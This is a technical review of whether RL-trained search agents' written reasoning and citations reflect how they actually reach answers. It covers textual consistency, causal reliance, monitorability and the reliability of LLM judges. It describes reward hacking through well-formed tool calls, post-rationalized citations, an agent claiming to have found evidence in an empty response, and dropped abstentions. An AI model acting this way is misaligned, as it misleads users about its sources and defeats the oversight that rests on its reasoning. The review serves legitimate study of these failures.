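# Transparency and faithfulness of reasoning in research agents trained with reinforcement learning

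## What a research agent does, and what it means for its reasoning to be faithful

A research agent is a language model that answers questions by looking things up. It searches, reads the results, reasons about them in writing, searches again if something is missing, and then writes an answer, usually with citations. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of output: a short answer when the question has a definite one, and a structured report with citations when the question is open-ended.

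Many of these agents now learn how to search and reason through reinforcement learning, in which an agent makes repeated attempts at a task and is trained on the scores they receive. The score often depends only on the final answer. The agent also produces a good deal of other text before it answers, and users naturally read this text, together with the citations, as an account of how the agent reached its answer. Faithfulness, in the broadest sense, is the degree to which that account matches how the agent actually reached it.

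### The trajectory

The full record of one run is called a trajectory. It alternates the agent's thoughts and search queries with the text the searches return, and ends with the answer. Older retrieve-and-answer systems fetch passages once and write a reply from them. A research agent repeats the cycle of thinking, searching and reading many times, and what it reads in one round can change what it looks for in the next.

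*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes a research agent formally. At step $t$, the agent has a research state $s_{t-1}$, which holds its plan, the evidence so far and its working notes. Based on this state, it chooses an action $a_t$, which can be to plan, search, read, analyse or synthesise. The action produces an output $o_t$, which updates the state. After the last step, the agent writes its report from the final state. Searching and reading bring in text from outside, while the other actions only produce more text written by the model. A claim in the report can therefore come from a web page or from the model, and the report looks much the same either way.

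*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that later work has largely kept. Paired markers show where each thought, query and answer begins and ends. When the model closes a query, generation stops, a search engine runs the query, and the software inserts the top three passages into the record between their own markers. The model then continues writing. The run ends when the model gives an answer or has used up its budget of actions, which is four by default. The model's instructions are to reason every time it receives new information, and to search only if it finds that it lacks some knowledge.

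In one example from the Search-R1 paper, the question is where the singer behind a perfume called Curious was born. A model trained to reason without a search engine wrote that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston". It could rely only on its parametric knowledge, meaning what it had learned in training, and that knowledge was wrong. The Search-R1 model looked up the perfume, read that it was Britney Spears's, looked up Spears, and read that she came from McComb, Mississippi. It then ran a third search, on McComb, before giving the right answer.

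Jin and colleagues interpret this extra search as self-verification. In the thought just before it, the model gives an odd reason for searching, writing that it still needs to find out which city and state "McComb, Mississippi" is. The two explanations differ even though the example was picked to show the system at its best. The search may have worked as a check, but we can't tell from the record which explanation, if either, is right.

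### Training by trial and score

As Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *ReSearch*, the model makes several complete attempts at the same question, and each attempt gets a score. Training then makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable, without showing the model how a good search should go.

The algorithm they use, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), judges each attempt against the others in its group. If $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, its advantage is

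$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over all attempts at that question. Say the model tries a question four times and gets it right twice, with a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which gives the right attempts an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Everything the model wrote in a right attempt then becomes somewhat more likely, including any thought that was beside the point and any search that contributed nothing. Search-R1 can train in this way too, though its default is an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate what score to expect.

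The same record also contains the retrieved passages, which the model did not write. All three systems described below therefore exclude these passages from the update and train the model only on its own words. When Jin and colleagues included the passages in the update, the average accuracy of their 7-billion-parameter model over seven sets of questions fell from 0.431 to 0.343.

The main alternative to reinforcement learning is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate finished examples. For a research agent, each example is a whole worked investigation, which is expensive to write and teaches the model one particular way of breaking up the problem. Li and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning doesn't require worked investigations. It needs a question, a reference answer and a reliable way to compare the two. Many developers still start with a small batch of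 example trajectories to teach the model the format, then train it further using scores on its answers.

Researchers were training search agents with reinforcement learning well before the current line of work began. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) gives WebGPT and GopherCite as earlier examples, whose rewards came from human preferences between answers. The current work dates from spring 2025, when three open systems appeared that later studies have often used as test subjects and baselines: Search-R1, ReSearch and DeepResearcher. *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) moved training from a fixed collection of documents to the live web, where pages can be missing, out of date or irrelevant. It also gave the agent a helper that reads long pages piece by piece and passes on the information relevant to the question.

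| System | What it searches during training | Score for one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | A 2018 copy of Wikipedia, three passages per query | 1 for an exact match with the reference answer, otherwise 0 |
| ReSearch | A 2018 copy of Wikipedia, five passages per query | Word overlap with the reference answer; if there is none, 0.1 for correct format and 0 without it |
| DeepResearcher | The live web | Word overlap with the reference answer; −1 for incorrect format |

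The overlap measure is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the fraction of the answer's words that occur in the reference and the fraction of the reference's words that occur in the answer. If the reference is "McComb, Mississippi", the answer "McComb" gets 1 on the first fraction and 0.5 on the second, for an F1 of about 0.67, while its exact-match score would be 0.

None of these scores depends on citations, or on anything about the thoughts except their format. Search-R1 is instructed to give only an answer, without explanation, so researchers can learn a lot from it about the link between evidence and reasoning, but they have to study other systems to learn about the link between a claim and its citation.

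Researchers also work on these three because they have access to them. OpenAI has acknowledged using reinforcement learning for its Deep Research agent, but Zheng and colleagues complained in 2025 that it had not disclosed the method. Search-R1 and ReSearch start from open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, which anyone with enough hardware can retrain, inspect and run many times. It is uncertain how far results from such models apply to commercial products.

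### One question, four failures

Answering the invented question "Where was the architect of the Orrin Street Library born?" takes two steps. The agent has to find out who the architect is before it can look up her birthplace.

A sound run might go as follows. The model writes that it needs the architect's name, and searches for "Orrin Street Library architect". The search returns a local history page that names Edda Varnholt. The model writes that it now needs Varnholt's birthplace, and searches for "Edda Varnholt birthplace". The search returns a short biography that describes Varnholt as a native of Halmby who grew up in Korsund and opened her first office there. The model writes that the biography gives Halmby as her birthplace. It answers "Halmby" and cites the biography.

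Suppose the model writes that it needs Varnholt's birthplace but then searches for "libraries opened in 1931". The query does not follow from the thought, and a reader can see this by comparing the two. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) examined each link in the trajectories of Search-R1, ReSearch and a third system, and reported that Search-R1's queries usually follow from its thoughts. Where Search-R1 fell short, the main cause was a thought that did not mention the next query at all, which is a milder fault than a thought that calls for a different search.

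The problem may arise one step later, when the model retrieves the biography but writes that the results do not give a birthplace, ignoring the page it just read. Zhou and colleagues report a real case from Search-R1. The question was about the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. The retrieved passage described the banker Walter Sachs as the son of Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman, which identifies Samuel Sachs as her husband. In its next thought, the model wrote that there was no information about Goldman's husband and his title. It then repeated its earlier search word for word and answered "partner".

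The thought is wrong about the husband but right about the title, since the passage gives none for Samuel. The word "partner" does appear in the passage, but as the position of Walter, the son. So the model may have taken its answer from the page that its written thought had just dismissed, though we can't tell from the text whether it did.

Alternatively, everything goes well until the model reaches Halmby in its final thought but then answers "Korsund", which does not follow from that thought. Zhou and colleagues report a real example, in which the question is about the genre associated with Wim Schuhmacher. The model settles on parapsychology and something called "Real Time Part" in its last thought, but answers "reality television".

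The last failure leaves no trace in the transcript. Suppose the model was trained on a biography of Varnholt and would have answered "Halmby" whatever the search returned. It runs the same searches, writes the same thoughts, gives the same answer and cites the same biography as in the sound run. The cited page supports the answer, but the model produced that answer from memory.

### What the terms mean

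*Textual consistency* holds when one part of a trajectory follows from another, judging only by the text. The stray query, the overlooked biography and the switch to Korsund all break it. The answer from memory is textually consistent, so consistency alone cannot show that one part of a trajectory caused another.

The missing property is *causal reliance*. A later part of a trajectory relies on an earlier part if changing the earlier part would change the later one. To test whether the agent relied on Varnholt's biography, a researcher can edit the biography to give Korsund as her birthplace and rerun the rest of the trajectory. An agent that relied on the page should now answer "Korsund", while one that answered from memory will still answer "Halmby".

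Researchers can also intervene inside the model. Language models draw on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. In *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute the probability of the model's next thought and query when it has access to the passages it has just retrieved. They then block the model's attention to those passages, change nothing else, and compute the probability of the same words again. If the probability barely changes, the model would have written much the same thing without the passages.

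Removing evidence doesn't always reveal whether an agent used it. An agent may know Halmby from training and also read it in the biography. If the answer stays the same without the biography, the page was not needed, but it may still have played a part when it was there. Editing the page to support a different answer is a more telling test because it makes the two sources conflict, though even then a model might reasonably distrust a page that contradicts much else it has learned.

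*Citation correctness* means that the cited source supports the claim, which a reader can check from the source and the claim alone. *Citation faithfulness* means that the model relied on the cited source when it made the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction and calls the failure in the memory case *post-rationalization*, which means that the model attaches a fitting source to a claim it would have made without that source.

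Their own example is a question about the capital of Germany. A model that answers "Berlin" and cites a page stating that Berlin is the capital may have used the page, or may have already known the answer and searched for a page that agreed, and the output would be identical. A model that matches words carelessly could also cite a page about Berlin's nightlife, which mentions the city but not that it is the capital. That citation would be both post-rationalized and incorrect. A source can also shape a claim without supporting it. If the biography had said only that Varnholt kept her Halmby accent all her life, and the model had concluded from this that she was born in Halmby, the citation would point to the true origin of the claim but would not support it.

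Wallat and colleagues formally define a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Correctness is therefore part of faithfulness in their definition, but it is useful to keep the two separate because an experiment normally measures only one of them. They also derive two properties that any faithful citation should have. If someone alters the relevant information in the source, the statement should change unless the model can reach it from another document or from memory. Adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation as long as the answer stays the same. They based an experiment on the second property.

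*Reasoning faithfulness* is whether the whole written account, not just the citation, reflects what actually produced the answer. In the memory case, the final thought, that the biography gives Halmby as the birthplace, is true of the biography but false as an explanation of the answer. The Goldman case may be the reverse, with the model denying any help from a page that supplied the answer. A model can therefore rely heavily on a page and still give a wrong account of how it used that page.

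*Monitorability* is how well an observer can detect a specified property of the model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. In the last of the Varnholt runs, an observer cannot tell whether the agent answered from memory, because the text is the same as in the sound run. If the model had written "I remember that Varnholt was from Halmby, and this page will do as a source", the observer would have known and could have acted on it. The citation would still be unfaithful, but the reasoning would be faithful.

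### One word for several things

The literature uses "faithfulness" for several of these properties. Zhou and colleagues examine "think-search faithfulness", "information-think faithfulness" and "think-answer faithfulness", but all three are forms of textual consistency. Another model or a simple word match compares neighbouring parts of the trajectory, without testing whether changing one part affects the next. Wallat and colleagues note that research on citations has often used "answer faithfulness" to mean that the cited document supports the statement, which is citation correctness. Work on explaining model predictions uses the word for a causal property, the match between an explanation and the process that produced the prediction. A training method that "improves faithfulness" may therefore have improved any of these properties, and improving one does not guarantee improving the others.

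A correct final answer cannot stand in for any of them either. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) tested two models on 3,869 questions without retrieval. A DeepSeek model gave exactly the reference answer to 36.65% of them, and Qwen3-32B to 18.58%. The paper takes the lower figure as confirmation that Qwen3-32B's correct answers depend on the evidence it receives. That interpretation is generous, because the model answered nearly one question in five without any evidence. A correct answer on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the search contributed to it, though these results do not show that an agent with a search engine ignores what it finds.

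An agent can give the right answer even when its search has visibly failed. *SOAR* (2026), a paper on training search agents, describes runs in which Search-R1 did not retrieve the key evidence, made up the missing piece, and still reached the correct answer. The paper says this happens occasionally and gives an example but no rate. Guo and colleagues describe a less conspicuous pattern called prior-driven reasoning, in which the agent forms its conclusion from parametric knowledge and uses the search mainly to confirm it. If the conclusion is correct, the run gets the same final-answer score as one in which the agent based its conclusion on the evidence.

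People who rely on a cited report rarely open every source, and they tend to assume that the agent took its claims from the pages it cites. An agent that writes from memory and adds sources afterwards will also do this when its memory is wrong. In medicine or law, where the documents are hard to check, readers may have no easy way to notice.

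## How rewarding only the answer weakens the link between evidence and reasoning

A correct answer from memory earns the same training score as a correct answer from a source because of the way developers usually compute that score. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, write the standard reward for research agents as

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{format}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{answer}}$$

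$R_{\text{format}}$ measures whether the run follows the required syntax, with properly closed markers and valid tool calls. $R_{\text{answer}}$ measures whether the final answer is correct. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much each part counts. Search-R1's exact-match score corresponds to $\lambda = 0$, while ReSearch and DeepResearcher combine format and answer correctness through fixed rules instead of a weighted sum.

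The format part of the reward matters mostly early in training. Once every attempt at a question is well formed, each reward equals $\lambda$ plus $(1-\lambda)$ times the answer score. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which cancels the $\lambda$, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the factor $1-\lambda$. The update then depends only on which answers were right.

### Equal credit for reading and remembering

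Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the question about Edda Varnholt, the invented architect who was born in Halmby and grew up in Korsund.

| Attempt | What the agent did | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Found the biography and took "Halmby" from it | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Found the biography, but answered "Halmby" from memory | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Found the biography, but answered "Korsund" | 0 | −1 |
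| 4 | Never found the biography and guessed "Korsund" | 0 | −1 |

Training reinforces attempt 2 as strongly as attempt 1. It also discourages all of attempt 3 as strongly as attempt 4, even though in attempt 3 the agent searched well and went wrong only at the end.

The advantage enters the update word by word. For each word the model wrote in attempt $i$, GRPO tries to increase

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

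where $\rho$ is the word's new probability divided by its old one. If $A_i$ is positive, the model gains by making the word more likely, and if it is negative, by making the word less likely. The clipping limits how far one update can go. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, there is nothing more to gain from a word in a successful attempt once its probability has risen by 20%. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

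Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *KnowGPO* that a single final reward can't reveal which steps were useful, redundant or harmful, because the same $A_i$ multiplies every word. Some of this error averages out over many attempts. The query that found the biography appears in attempts 1, 2 and 3, so it is reinforced twice and discouraged once, and a useful query should be reinforced overall. But a thought like "the biography gives Halmby as her birthplace" is also reinforced overall, whether or not the biography had anything to do with the answer.

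Outcome rewards still favour evidence when evidence makes the agent more accurate. If a model can answer one question in five from memory but four in five by reading the page, the attempts that use the page will receive most of the positive advantages. The incentive to read disappears on questions the model already knows, because when every attempt is right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

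The choice of training questions therefore matters a great deal. Li and colleagues' requirements for reinforcement learning data include that a question should draw on more than one document and that the model should not be able to answer it from memory or from a single page. Search-R1's training questions come from two public datasets, Natural Questions (2019) and HotpotQA (2018), and a model may well have seen many of the facts in them already.

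Reinforcement learning can also make a model better at earning the reward from memory. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), a study of factual recall, sampled 128 answers to each question from a model before training. After reinforcement learning on other questions, the model's top answer was correct for 6–13% of the questions where all 128 samples had been wrong. Since training had never covered these facts, the model probably already held them and became better at producing them. The study was about recall, so it doesn't show how much this happens in an agent that can search.

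### Why agents stop admitting that they found nothing

An agent that depends on evidence should decline to answer when the evidence is missing. Exact match scores an abstention 0, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess can score higher than an abstention but never lower. Suppose an agent fails to find the evidence in all four attempts, abstains three times and guesses correctly once. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the guess gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each abstention gets −0.58. If the guess had been wrong, all four attempts would have scored 0 and every advantage would have been 0.

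*EchoSpec* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with the Search-R1 method, which rewards only the final answer, and tested it on questions after deleting the supporting evidence from the collection. Before training, the model declined to answer 47% of these questions. Within 100 training steps, that figure had fallen to 3–14% across three repetitions. The published Search-R1 model also declines to answer 5–15 percentage points less often than the model it started from, on all seven question sets tested.

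This is good before-and-after evidence that outcome training weakens one part of the link, because after training, whether the agent answers depends less on whether it found anything. It doesn't prove that the answers come from memory, since an agent can also guess from the passages that remain. The same study found that search agents weigh evidence well once they have it, and that their main weakness is reaching it. The agents tended to stop searching early as the researchers added "echoes", passages that repeat a claim without being the primary evidence. With one echo, 53–72% of trajectories reached the primary evidence, but with eight, only 20–31% did.

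### Why retrieval is more exposed than code

Ma and colleagues argue that retrieval is especially vulnerable because nobody can directly observe whether an agent used what it retrieved. When an agent runs a program to calculate a number, the output often becomes the answer, and a failure usually shows up as an error message or a wrong value. A retrieved page, however, affects the answer only through the agent's reading of it. The agent can call the search tool correctly, receive the page, and then write a plausible next thought without using it.

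The difference is one of degree, because an agent could also ignore a program's output. But it is unlikely to multiply two ten-digit numbers correctly from memory, while it may well recall where a public figure was born.

A page's relevance also doesn't show whether it affected the agent's work. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) tested this by deleting one document at a time from what an agent had read and replaying the rest of the run. It scored each deletion by whether the answer got worse, whether the next query found less of the required evidence, and whether the agent needed more turns. Across 23,322 observations from 1,000 HotpotQA questions, this score had almost no correlation with a standard measure of how useful the document was by itself (rank correlation −0.026). An agent may get the idea for its next search from a document that looks marginal, and it can read a useful-looking one without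 any effect on the run.

### Tool-call hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Ma and colleagues define *tool-call hacking* as a form of it in which an agent scores well by making well-formed tool calls and giving correct answers, but its reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools return.

They attribute the problem to training signals that mainly reward the act of calling tools, but their formula supports only a narrower claim. It rewards correct syntax and correct answers, and does not reward additional calls. This gives the agent little incentive to use what the tools return when it can already answer the question.

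They describe two signs of tool-call hacking. First, the agent relies on a few tools, or on a fixed pattern of calls, whatever the question. Second, when the returned content changes meaningfully, the agent's reasoning and answer don't change to match. Only the second sign tests the property in the definition, but most of their measurements concern the first.

To track the choice of tools, they compute the normalised entropy

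$$\tilde{H} = -\frac{\sum_{i} p_i \log p_i}{\log K}$$

where $K$ is the number of available tools and $p_i$ is the share of calls that go to tool $i$. The value is 1 if the agent spreads its calls evenly and 0 if it uses a single tool. For an agent with three tools that divides its calls 94.6%, 3.2% and 2.2%, it is about 0.22.

DeepResearcher's entropy fell over the course of training. An agent trained with the paper's own evidence-based rewards varied more at first and then settled at an intermediate value. Ma and colleagues also trained a version of DeepResearcher with more tools and its usual format and answer rewards. In a sample of its runs, 94.6% of calls went to web search, which returns titles and snippets, and 3.2% went to the browser, which opens the pages. Their explanation is that training reinforces a tool that happens to earn reward early, and the agent gradually stops trying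 the others.

Falling entropy is only indirect evidence of hacking. An agent may settle on one tool because it is the best one, and snippets may be enough for many of these questions. The agent could still base its answer on the snippets it reads. An agent could also spread its calls evenly across tools and ignore the results.

A test with a deliberately irrelevant tool gives better evidence that DeepResearcher chooses tools badly. When Ma and colleagues added such a tool, the agent's score fell from 38.9 to 31.8 on one set of biomedical questions and from 42.1 to 37.6 on another. An agent that had good reasons for relying on web search should have been able to ignore the added tool. But the test is only weak evidence about whether the agent uses what its tools return.

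The most direct test in the paper replaces the text of a tool's response with the single word "content" and keeps the surrounding structure. In the published example, DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information it was looking for and moved on to the next item. The agent trained with evidence-based rewards wrote that there was no relevant information and that it would try another tool.

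DeepResearcher's thought is false, and it shows that the agent can confidently report evidence that does not exist. Ma and colleagues report that the pattern holds across questions and steps, but they print only one thought from each agent and don't say how often the pattern occurs. They also don't run the test on the model before reinforcement learning. The model may already have made the same mistake, in which case outcome rewards failed to correct it rather than caused it.

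### Do agents search only to confirm what they know?

No 2026 study appears to have measured how often agents trained by reinforcement learning answer from parametric knowledge and search only to confirm their answers. The closest, *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), tests large current models in a shared search setup. It does not compare any model before and after reinforcement learning, so it can describe the behaviour but cannot show what caused it.

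The study begins with BrowseComp, a collection of difficult questions meant to require long web searches. Without tools, the model MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of them correctly in at least one of four attempts. The study then used a version with a fixed library of documents to trace where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, more than half the queries used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning. When an agent retrieved a document supporting the answer, the evidence appeared in its reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

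These figures suggest that the agents rely heavily on their own guesses, but guessing is not necessarily a fault. A human researcher with a hard question will also think of a candidate answer and look it up. The measure of evidence use also misses evidence that the agent used later or without mentioning it.

In another experiment, *LiveBrowseComp* removed every document that supported the correct answer but left the search tool working. On average, the models got 26.1% of questions right at least once in four attempts without tools, but only 6.2% with the altered search. The paper interprets this as a sign that agents use search to confirm their hypotheses and do worse when they find no confirmation.

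This result doesn't fit the simplest version of that explanation, because an agent that answered from memory and ignored what it found would have kept its answer. These agents gave up answers they could have produced without searching, perhaps because the remaining documents, many of them chosen to be misleading, led them to different answers. That is causal reliance on retrieved text, though a harmful kind. The instructions may also explain part of the gap. Without tools, the models were told to commit to a candidate and make their best guess when unsure, while the standard search instructions asked for rigorous investigation across several sources.

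The researchers also wrote 335 new questions that depend on facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, 14 to 36 points below their BrowseComp scores. People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 31% of the new questions and 30% of the old ones. So memory probably inflates scores on the older questions, but the agents can also find a good deal that they could not have remembered.

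*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that retrieval matters more than the memory results might suggest. The researchers ran six agents on 830 questions from the same fixed-library version of BrowseComp, where human annotators had marked the documents sufficient to derive each answer. When they compared agents on the same question, those that retrieved such a document usually answered correctly, while those that missed it almost never did.

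This makes it unlikely that the agents often answer these questions correctly without finding the evidence. However, they could still be searching to confirm an answer they already suspect. Putting the suspected answer in the query makes the right document much easier to find, so correct answers and retrieved documents would tend to occur together even if the answers came from memory.

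## Checking whether each step follows from the one before

An observer who has only the transcript can check whether each step follows from the one before, but can't delete a document and rerun the agent. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues apply this kind of check to search agents. They score the links from each thought to the next query, from retrieved passages to the next thought, and from the last thought to the answer.

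### What each check compares

| Check | Text compared | Grader | A pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-search | A thought and the query after it | An entailment model and, separately, an LLM judge | The query follows from the thought |
| Information-think | Retrieved passages and the thought after them | An LLM judge | The thought takes the passages into account |
| Think-answer | The last thought and the final answer | An entailment model and, separately, a substring match | The thought supports the answer, or at least contains its words |

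An entailment model takes two texts and decides whether the second follows from the first. It works best on full statements, but a query such as "Edda Varnholt birthplace" is not a statement. Xu and colleagues expected strict entailment to miss queries that a thought motivates only implicitly, so they also gave the thought-query pairs to an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told the judge to pass a query if it is clearly based on the reasoning and follows from it.

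The definition of the link from passages to thought is stricter than the test for it. The definition requires the thought to be a valid synthesis, summary or deduction from what the agent has just retrieved, but the judge is told only to decide whether the reasoning "considers" that information. If the model misread the biography and wrote that it gives Korsund as Varnholt's birthplace, it would still have considered the page, so a judge who took the instruction literally would pass a thought that fails the definition. The standard may be stricter in practice, because Xu and colleagues present the Goldman thought as a failure even though it discusses Walter Sachs, the subject of the retrieved passage. A thought that correctly dismisses irrelevant passages also passes, so a high score doesn't mean the search found anything useful.

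For the link to the answer, Xu and colleagues describe an answer as faithful if the knowledge gathered over the whole trajectory supports it, but both of their tests use only the last thought. An agent could fail if it established that the answer is Halmby in its second thought and ended with "I now have what I need", while another could pass by making up "Halmby" in its last thought without a source.

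Checking only the last thought can also miss a change in the model's conclusion. The *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes a case in which a model's visual search succeeded and its reasoning reached the correct judgement. The model then drew too fine a distinction between closely related concepts, overrode that judgement, and gave an answer that contradicted it. If a model does this within its last thought, the answer matches that thought, so the check does not detect the reversal.

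### Results for three search agents

Xu and colleagues ran these checks on published versions of three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and DeSA, all of which they describe as trained with outcome rewards. They tested the agents on general questions from Natural Questions and on HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. The table covers the 7-billion-parameter versions, and each cell gives the Natural Questions figure first and the HotpotQA figure second.

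| Agent | Exact-match accuracy | Think-search (judge) | Information-think (judge) | Think-answer (substring) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.480 / 0.433 | 0.935 / 0.817 | 0.685 / 0.564 | 0.808 / 0.774 |
| Search-R1 with format reward | 0.488 / 0.436 | 0.906 / 0.827 | 0.241 / 0.236 | 0.032 / 0.122 |
| ReSearch (base model) | 0.396 / 0.406 | 0.869 / 0.808 | 0.707 / 0.586 | 0.877 / 0.912 |
| DeSA | 0.468 / 0.424 | 0.627 / 0.256 | 0.255 / 0.160 | 0.575 / 0.485 |

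Search-R1 and ReSearch usually search for the information their reasoning identifies as needed, but they do worse at responding to the search results. On Natural Questions, about three in ten of Search-R1's thoughts fail to take the retrieved passages into account, and on HotpotQA more than four in ten do. Training with outcome rewards would be expected to neglect this link between the retrieved passages and the agent's reasoning. But the comparison includes only trained agents, so it can't show whether training weakened the link or left it unchanged.

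Accuracy predicts these scores poorly. DeSA answers almost as many Natural Questions correctly as Search-R1, but its information-think score is less than half of Search-R1's. ReSearch answers fewer and scores slightly higher.

Xu and colleagues also state that every model they evaluated has high think-search faithfulness, but their figures for DeSA contradict this. On HotpotQA, the judge passed only 25.6% of DeSA's queries and 36.1% of the queries from a smaller DeSA model.

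Small differences in these scores mean little, because a later table in the same paper gives Search-R1 an information-think score of 0.762 on Natural Questions instead of 0.685. The score also depends heavily on the questions. In the same table, it falls to 0.349 on 2WikiMultihopQA, another set that requires several facts.

### What happened when training rewarded the format

The second row of the table shows a version of Search-R1 trained with an additional reward for correct format. Its accuracy on Natural Questions was 0.8 percentage points higher, or about 29 more correct answers out of 3,610. When Xu and colleagues re-evaluated both versions on their own machines, the format version was 1.2 points better on Natural Questions and 0.7 points worse on HotpotQA. Accuracy hardly changed, but the information-think score on Natural Questions fell from 0.685 to 0.241 and the think-answer score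 fell from 0.808 to 0.032.

Xu and colleagues read some of the traces to find out why. After receiving documents, the model often wrote nothing about them and went straight to what it would look for next. It also tended to keep searching until it had used up its searches and had to answer. In their example, the model writes in its last thought only that it needs to find out who got the first Nobel Prize in Physics. It then answers "Wilhelm Röntgen", which is correct but doesn't follow from anything in that thought.

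The think-search score stayed high, at 0.906, because a thought that only announces the next query always matches that query. An agent can therefore score well on this check while writing almost no reasoning.

The format version's accuracy suggests that it uses the pages it retrieves, even though its thoughts barely mention them. It answers 48.8% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 29.7% for one of the baselines Xu and colleagues list, a model trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine. Most of that gap probably comes from the retrieved pages.

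A format reward can presumably check that a thought is present without checking its content, so a single empty sentence would score as well as a careful summary. But format rewards don't always lead to empty thoughts. ReSearch also gives a small reward for correct format when an answer is wrong, and it has the highest information-think scores in the table. The evidence for the collapse comes from one pair of published models, which may differ in other ways.

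### How far to trust the graders

Two graders who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time, even if they never pick out the same failures. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs on which the graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each passes a pair. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

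For Search-R1's queries on Natural Questions, the judge and the entailment model agree on 94.7% of pairs, but Xu and colleagues report a kappa of only 0.058. They attribute the low value to the small number of failures, but that can't fully explain it. The two graders pass 93.5% and 95.1% of pairs, so chance agreement is about 89.2% and kappa should be about 0.51. The published figures therefore can't all describe the same set of pairs. There may be a copying error elsewhere in the table, because a ReSearch model's two think-search scores are identical to Search-R1's two think-answer scores. Both graders pass most of Search-R1's queries, but it is unclear whether they agree on which ones fail.

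Agreement between the graders is lower for answers. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the substring match passes 80.8% of answers and the entailment model 58.3%, with 75.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.456. From a manual check, Xu and colleagues concluded that the entailment model often rejects sound pairs because the answers are so short. A bare name such as "Halmby" makes no claim that could follow from anything. Xu and colleagues therefore chose the substring match as their standard measure.

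The substring match has the opposite weakness. If the last thought were "Varnholt grew up in Korsund, but the biography gives Halmby as her birthplace", the answer "Korsund" would pass. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) warns of the same problem in experiments where researchers add a hint to a question and look for it in the model's reasoning. A model may repeat the hint but reject it or decide on other grounds, so word matching can overestimate faithfulness. The study instead used an LLM judge, which agreed with human annotators 80% of the time.

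The substring match can also be too strict, since it fails any answer that paraphrases the thought. It usually passes more answers than the entailment model, but for the 3-billion-parameter DeSA model on Natural Questions it passes 45.2% and the entailment model passes 72.6%. The two checks agree on fewer than half the thought-answer pairs, and kappa is slightly negative.

The information-think judge has the best support. One author labelled 100 pairs by hand, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same label for 87 of them (kappa 0.739). Because an LLM judge is slow and expensive, Xu and colleagues also trained a smaller model to imitate the labels of an earlier judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The smaller model's labels matched the human's on 91 pairs. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the same 3,000 examples twice, its labels matched on 92%, so some of the remaining disagreement is noise in the judge.

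The smaller model is less reliable on writing unlike its training data. It was trained on Search-R1's trajectories, and on Natural Questions its judgments match the Claude judge's for 88% of Search-R1's thoughts but only 73.2% of the format version's. This matters if developers use the model as a reward during training, as Xu and colleagues later do, because training changes how the agent writes.

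Broader tests of LLM judges give further reasons for caution. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) used reasoning traces that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. A prompted LLM judge was the strongest kind of detector it tested, but the judge performed worse on questions the model had answered wrongly, where an observer most needs it to be reliable.

*C2-Faith* (2026) took sound chains of reasoning and either replaced a step with one that didn't follow or deleted steps. LLM judges were much worse at locating a bad step than at detecting that there was one. They also rated incomplete chains as more complete than they were. A judge that overrates completeness might pass a thought that uses one convenient sentence from a page and leaves out the rest.

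### Checking whole trajectories

Pairwise checks can miss an error that an agent makes early and then builds on. If the agent decides in its second thought that someone other than Varnholt designed the library, every later query and thought may follow logically from that mistake.

In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in 2,790 complete trajectories, which they produced by running 465 tasks with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each in two agent frameworks. They divided each trajectory into spans, which are stretches of work towards one local goal, such as checking a candidate. A span counts as an error if it introduces, relies on, amplifies or finalises a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affects the path to the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes that the agent later corrects do not count.

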